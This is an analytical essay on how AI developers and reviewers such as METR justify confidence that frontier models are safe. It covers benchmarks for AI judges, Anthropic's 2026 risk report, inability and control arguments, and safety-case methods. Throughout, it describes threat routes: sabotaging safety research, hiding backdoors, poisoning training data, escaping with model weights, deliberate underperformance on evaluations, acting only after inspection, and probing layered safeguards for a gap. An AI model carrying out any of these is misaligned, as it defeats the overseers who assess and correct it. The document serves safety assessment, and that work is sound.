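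### AI systems as judges of safety research

AI tools can help assessors only if the tools have good judgement. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this for one important task, judging proposals for AI safety research. A model is given two proposals and must pick the one an experienced researcher preferred.

The benchmark was hard to build because experienced researchers often disagree. Ten of them scored 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, first alone and then again after discussing their disagreements in pairs. Before discussion, their preferences matched other researchers' only 53% of the time, hardly better than chance. After discussion, agreement was 68% for judgements that a researcher felt strongly confident about, but 49% across all judgements. Baig and colleagues kept only strongly confident judgements in which the two scores differed by at least two points out of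 five. This left 92 pairs, on which they estimate that researchers agree 77% of the time.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs. Nearly all the others, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best models at general tasks, scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. With so few pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten points, so even Fable 5's lead over chance is narrow.

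Some of the errors had identifiable causes. Changing the order of the two proposals shifted the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. When the researchers removed the question, accuracy on pairs written for the same question rose by 17 points, though there were only 18 such pairs.

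A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that *TASTE* gave neither the researchers nor Fable 5 a fair chance. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and Fable 5 used little computation and could not search the web. More effort does seem to help, since Fable 5's score rose from 48% at its lowest effort setting to 60% at its highest.

TASTE doesn't bound how often a model misjudges safety research, because it measures agreement with human researchers rather than whether the research would have succeeded. A model with better judgment than the researchers would lose points whenever it correctly disagreed with them. So the benchmark can show that today's models fall short of experts, but it can't be used to identify a superhuman judge.

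A judge is easier to train and test when developers can compare its verdicts with measured results, but for many safety questions the result is a future event that everyone hopes to prevent. Lean proofs and research plans differ in the same way, since software can check whether a proof is valid but not whether a plan is good.

Assessors who have known bad cases can at least calculate how much evidence a model's approval provides. *SoundnessBench* (2026) asked models to judge whether research proposals were sound and compared their answers with those of human experts. With an ordinary prompt, the older open model Llama 3.3 70B approved every sound proposal but also 94.6% of the unsound ones. Its approval therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1 / 0.946, or about 1.06. If half of all proposals are sound, approval raises the probability that a proposal is sound from 50% to only 51%.

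When a prompt told the model to be harsh, it approved 74.4% of sound proposals and 44.4% of unsound ones. This raises the likelihood ratio to about 1.7 and the probability that an approved proposal is sound to 63%. An assessor who wanted 99% confidence from such approvals alone would need about nine judges of this quality with independent errors, and models trained on similar data are unlikely to have independent errors.

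## What present assurances about frontier AI rest on

People already claim justified confidence that today's most capable models will not cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's 186-page risk report of August 2026 makes the most detailed public claim of this kind. It covers the models that existed on 15 July, chiefly Claude Mythos 5 and "Model 2", a slightly more capable system that the company uses only internally. Anthropic assesses three dangers separately: misaligned models, the automation of AI research, and chemical and biological weapons.

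Anthropic has recently raised its rating of the risk from misalignment. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) rated the risk from that summer's models "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic used almost the same words for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. By August the rating was "low", a change that Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next model, Mythos 5.1, attributes to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. These ratings are all verbal, so an assessor can't directly compare them with a numerical limit such as one in ten million per year.

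### How Anthropic builds its claim

Anthropic calls a computation inside a model misaligned if it could influence the model's output and a reasonable person who fully understood the computation would object to it, for instance because it is unethical or illegal. Honest mistakes and sloppy code don't count as misaligned, although the February report on Opus 4.6 had included innocent mistakes among the possible causes of catastrophe.

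The report divides misalignment into kinds. Pervasive misalignment appears across a broad range of inputs, so training or testing should reveal it. Context-dependent misalignment appears only in conditions narrow enough for developers to miss. For each kind,

risk = probability that it exists × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent.

| Kind of misalignment | Does it exist, and how harmful is it? | Would safeguards prevent a catastrophe? |
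|---|---|---|
| Known | Yes, but the expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Expected harm is low, with less confidence | Likely |

Readers can put different numbers on these words. If "very unlikely" means 1% and "somewhat likely" means 60%, the chance that severe pervasive misalignment exists and gets past the safeguards is 0.01 × 0.4, or one in 250. If they mean 0.1% and 70%, it is about one in 3,300. Even at the lower figure, the risk of disaster would meet Buhl and colleagues' illustrative limit of one in ten million per year only if fewer than about one in 3,000 such cases led to disaster.

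The report also claims that deliberately engineered misalignment poses a low risk and that its list of eight routes to catastrophe is sufficient. The routes include sabotaging safety research, hiding backdoors in code, poisoning the training data of future models, and escaping with a copy of the model's own weights. The commentator Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, considers the list useful but not sufficient. A developer that prepares for eight listed dangers learns little about how well it would handle one it hadn't prepared for.

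According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's claims taken together imply a "very low" risk, and the company raised the rating to "low" out of caution. Ord and colleagues recommend this kind of correction, which raises a risk estimate to allow for the chance that the argument behind it is wrong. Because Anthropic made the correction in words rather than numbers, nobody can tell whether it was large enough.

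### The claim that supports the others

Anthropic's first claim is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight the company relies on. The evidence is that they perform poorly at reasoning without writing out their steps, keeping things out of their written reasoning, disguising their actions and choosing when to act. Anthropic's earlier *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview assessed similar abilities under headings such as "secret keeping" and "careful and decisive action".

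Much of the remaining argument depends on this claim, because it treats the absence of observed misbehaviour as evidence that there is little to find. Suppose an assessor starts with a 10% suspicion that a model is severely misaligned, and a well-aligned model always leaves a clean record. If tests and monitoring would miss only 5% of severely misaligned models, a clean record reduces the suspicion to

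0.1 × 0.05 / (0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9) ≈ 0.6%.

If the model can hide anything, the suspicion stays at 10%. An assessor who is 90% confident that the model can't hide has to use the average miss rate, 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 100% = 14.5%, which lowers the suspicion to 1.6%. That is nearly three times what it would be if the assessor were certain. Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if the claim that the model can't hide were false, and its list of limitations begins with the possibility that covert capabilities are stronger than it believes.

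Mowshowitz thinks the claim is probably true for now, but objects that the evidence comes from evaluations, which a model might recognise.

Monitoring provides further support. Anthropic argues that a model trying to cause reversible harm inside the company would probably need several attempts, many of them where the company is watching, and that the company would notice at least one and respond. If monitors have an independent 20% chance of noticing each attempt, they have an 89% chance of noticing at least one out of ten, but only a 20% chance of noticing a model that needs one attempt. Anthropic (2025) had already acknowledged this weakness in the pilot report, which found strong reassurance against harms that require long, reliable and undetected work, but less against one-off actions.

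Mowshowitz also doubts that Anthropic would notice. He points to the break-ins during hacking exercises, which the company found only when events at OpenAI led it to search old records. He is particularly unconvinced that Anthropic could reliably stop a future model from escaping with its weights, or limit the damage if one did.

### What the outside reviewers accepted

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (October 2026) assessed the misalignment argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling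 out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

That last doubt may be the most serious, because Anthropic might then have reached much the same conclusion about a more dangerous model.

The reviewers, Jurkovic and colleagues, saw only slightly more than the public did. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Examples missing from the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than it appeared from the public evidence. Anthropic could veto the review or redact parts of it, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's checks.

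After reviewing a report by Anthropic in May, METR (2026) also agreed that Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk of catastrophe by automating research, but it found the report's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how staff used the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample, coarse answer options and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because its own evaluations indicated that the model couldn't automate research in key areas, and because nobody had publicly reported the model doing so.

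Anthropic and METR thus gave the same rating for different reasons, and what to expect from the next model depends on the reason. If the risk is low because training gives models good aims, it may stay low as they become more capable. But if it is low because models can't carry out a complicated plan without getting caught, it will rise as they improve, unless something else changes.

### Why inability arguments expire

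An inability argument rests on the premises that a certain kind of catastrophe requires certain abilities and that tests show the model lacks them. The model's aims then don't matter, so assessors don't have to find out what it would do when nobody is testing it. This makes an inability argument much easier to support than a claim about alignment.

The main way a model could defeat the tests is by doing badly on purpose. METR looked for this when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), another AI system reviewed GPT-5's written reasoning, which helped METR conclude that deliberate underperformance was unlikely. OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" also made METR more confident that the results weren't misleading. METR expected that extending this approach to more capable models would take considerable work.

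An inability argument can lose its force quickly. Suppose a successful act of sabotage takes ten steps, and failing any one of them exposes the model. If the chances of success at each step are independent, the chance of completing all ten changes as follows:

| Chance of success at each step | Chance of completing all ten |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 95% | 60% |

In this example, a model that is right half the time is almost harmless, but one that is right 95% of the time is more likely than not to succeed. Developers are trying to make this kind of improvement because customers want agents that complete long tasks reliably.

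The inability argument is weakening in practice for automated AI research. Anthropic still rates the risk from such research as low, but according to a news story on Webull, the company is less confident than before because its most concrete task-based evaluations have begun to "saturate", so they no longer register improvements. An inability argument needs an upper limit on a model's ability, and a saturated test can only provide a lower one. Mowshowitz reports that Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's own researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5.

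METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agrees that the July models posed a low catastrophic risk but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. A companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows how hard it has become for outsiders to check such a judgement. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it.

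Present assurances therefore give almost no reason to think that developers will be able to assure the safety of superhuman AI in the same way. A superhuman system has many of the abilities that today's models reassuringly lack, so the second premise is false for it. But this weakness doesn't show that adequate confidence will remain unattainable. METR criticized the evidence in particular reports about particular models, and better evidence could address some of those criticisms.

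Other kinds of argument do not require a weak model. In *Safety Cases* (2024), Joshua Clymer and colleagues describe a control argument (safeguards would prevent a catastrophe even if the model tried to cause one) and a trustworthiness argument (the model would not try). Anthropic already uses both, but METR was unwilling to base its conclusion mainly on either.

### Methods from safety engineering

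Some safety engineers think that AI developers have neglected methods that would help. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* points out that advocates of safety cases for frontier AI justify them by citing their success in nuclear power, aviation and other industries. This justification works only if developers also adopt the methods that made safety cases useful there, not just the name and the format.

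In the paper's comparison with jet engines, an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, such as how to limit the harm from a bird strike, and not just because test aircraft didn't crash. For a language model, comparable decisions might include removing material about weapons from the training data, or rejecting a design that would make the model's reasoning harder to read. The paper also argues that careful organisation may matter more as systems become more capable and harder to understand, and criticises the suggestion that arguments about a company's safety culture matter only for weak systems.

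This criticism identifies work that developers could start now. Its main limitation is that classical assurance depends on near-complete understanding of a system's critical parts. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), assurance specialists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby consider such understanding infeasible for machine learning. They recommend minimising trust in the AI and surrounding it with simpler, better-understood systems that guard against its failures.

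But some guards can't be simple. A self-driving car's guard has to recognise other vehicles, which requires machine learning. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest reducing this dependence on machine learning with diverse components and several layers of defence. A guard for a model that writes code or advises a government would have to recognise harmful code or advice, and a superhuman model might produce harm that no simpler system could recognise.

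### Accidents and opponents

Methods designed for accidents may also be unsuited to a system that could work against them. Unlike a faulty pump, such a system might wait until an inspection is over before it misbehaves. If two barriers each miss one accident in a hundred, and their failures are independent, both miss only one in ten thousand. But a capable system looking for a way past them doesn't choose its attempts at random, so it may find the one in ten thousand that works, and the calculated figure then offers little protection.

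Engineers have traditionally separated safety from security for this reason. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* cites earlier work by Alexander and colleagues, who found significant differences between the two and practical difficulties in applying assurance cases to security. The paper also says that safety engineers find the term "national security safety case", which appears in the AI literature, surprising.

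An AI model might try to get past its safeguards, so its safety case can't simply copy a reactor's. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute have sketched an AI safety case, based on control, that considers this possibility. To test such a case, developers can have a strong team search for attacks with the model's help and measure how often the attacks succeed. This test becomes less reliable once the model is better than the team at finding attacks.

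### Whether companies will do the work in time

In *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases if timelines are short* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, puts the chance that companies will produce such cases in time at below 20%. His forecast is about effort and time, and does not imply that such cases are impossible. Slower development or a larger effort could prove it wrong, whereas neither would help if no obtainable evidence could be enough.

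Someone who has to decide about a system before the evidence exists lacks adequate confidence, whether or not it could eventually be reached. If Greenblatt is right, delay is valuable because researchers can use the time, but if adequate confidence is impossible, delay only postpones the same decision.

Greenblatt also worries that writing safety cases has bad "epistemic effects", and he would prefer developers to focus on gathering evidence about risk. A team whose task is to argue that a model is safe may stop looking once it has a persuasive argument. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* responds that safety engineers have long criticised this failure as "paper safety", and that making a proper safety case involves collecting evidence about risks throughout development. The two sides largely agree about what developers should do but disagree about whether the term "safety case" encourages it.

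### What developers have committed to

In 2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company will handle dangerous capabilities, committed it to developing affirmative cases about misalignment for future, highly capable models. The pilot report of October 2025 was practice for this. Anthropic's commitments had changed by 2026, and under version 3 of the policy it now publishes risk reports every three to six months.

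*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports the policy advocate Nathan Calvin's objection that version 3 also drops the commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if the company can't provide enough assurance about risk. Calvin adds that a second, weaker framework has no binding provisions on the use of models inside the company. Dario Amodei defends both changes as necessary for flexibility and lists costly steps Anthropic has taken for safety, including delaying a Mythos model and filtering biological requests very strictly.

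Google DeepMind also includes safety cases in its framework, and in September 2025 it extended its safety case reviews from public launches to some large-scale internal uses. OpenAI, by contrast, said in its April 2025 framework that it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

Outside scrutiny has since increased. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* of the risk that AI agents used inside the companies might operate without authorisation. But Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, had the power to request an external review of the August report and, according to Mowshowitz, did not use it.

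If Calvin describes version 3 correctly, Anthropic has committed to publish an argument but not to stop if the argument fails, so it is free to keep using a model even when its reviewers find the evidence inadequate.
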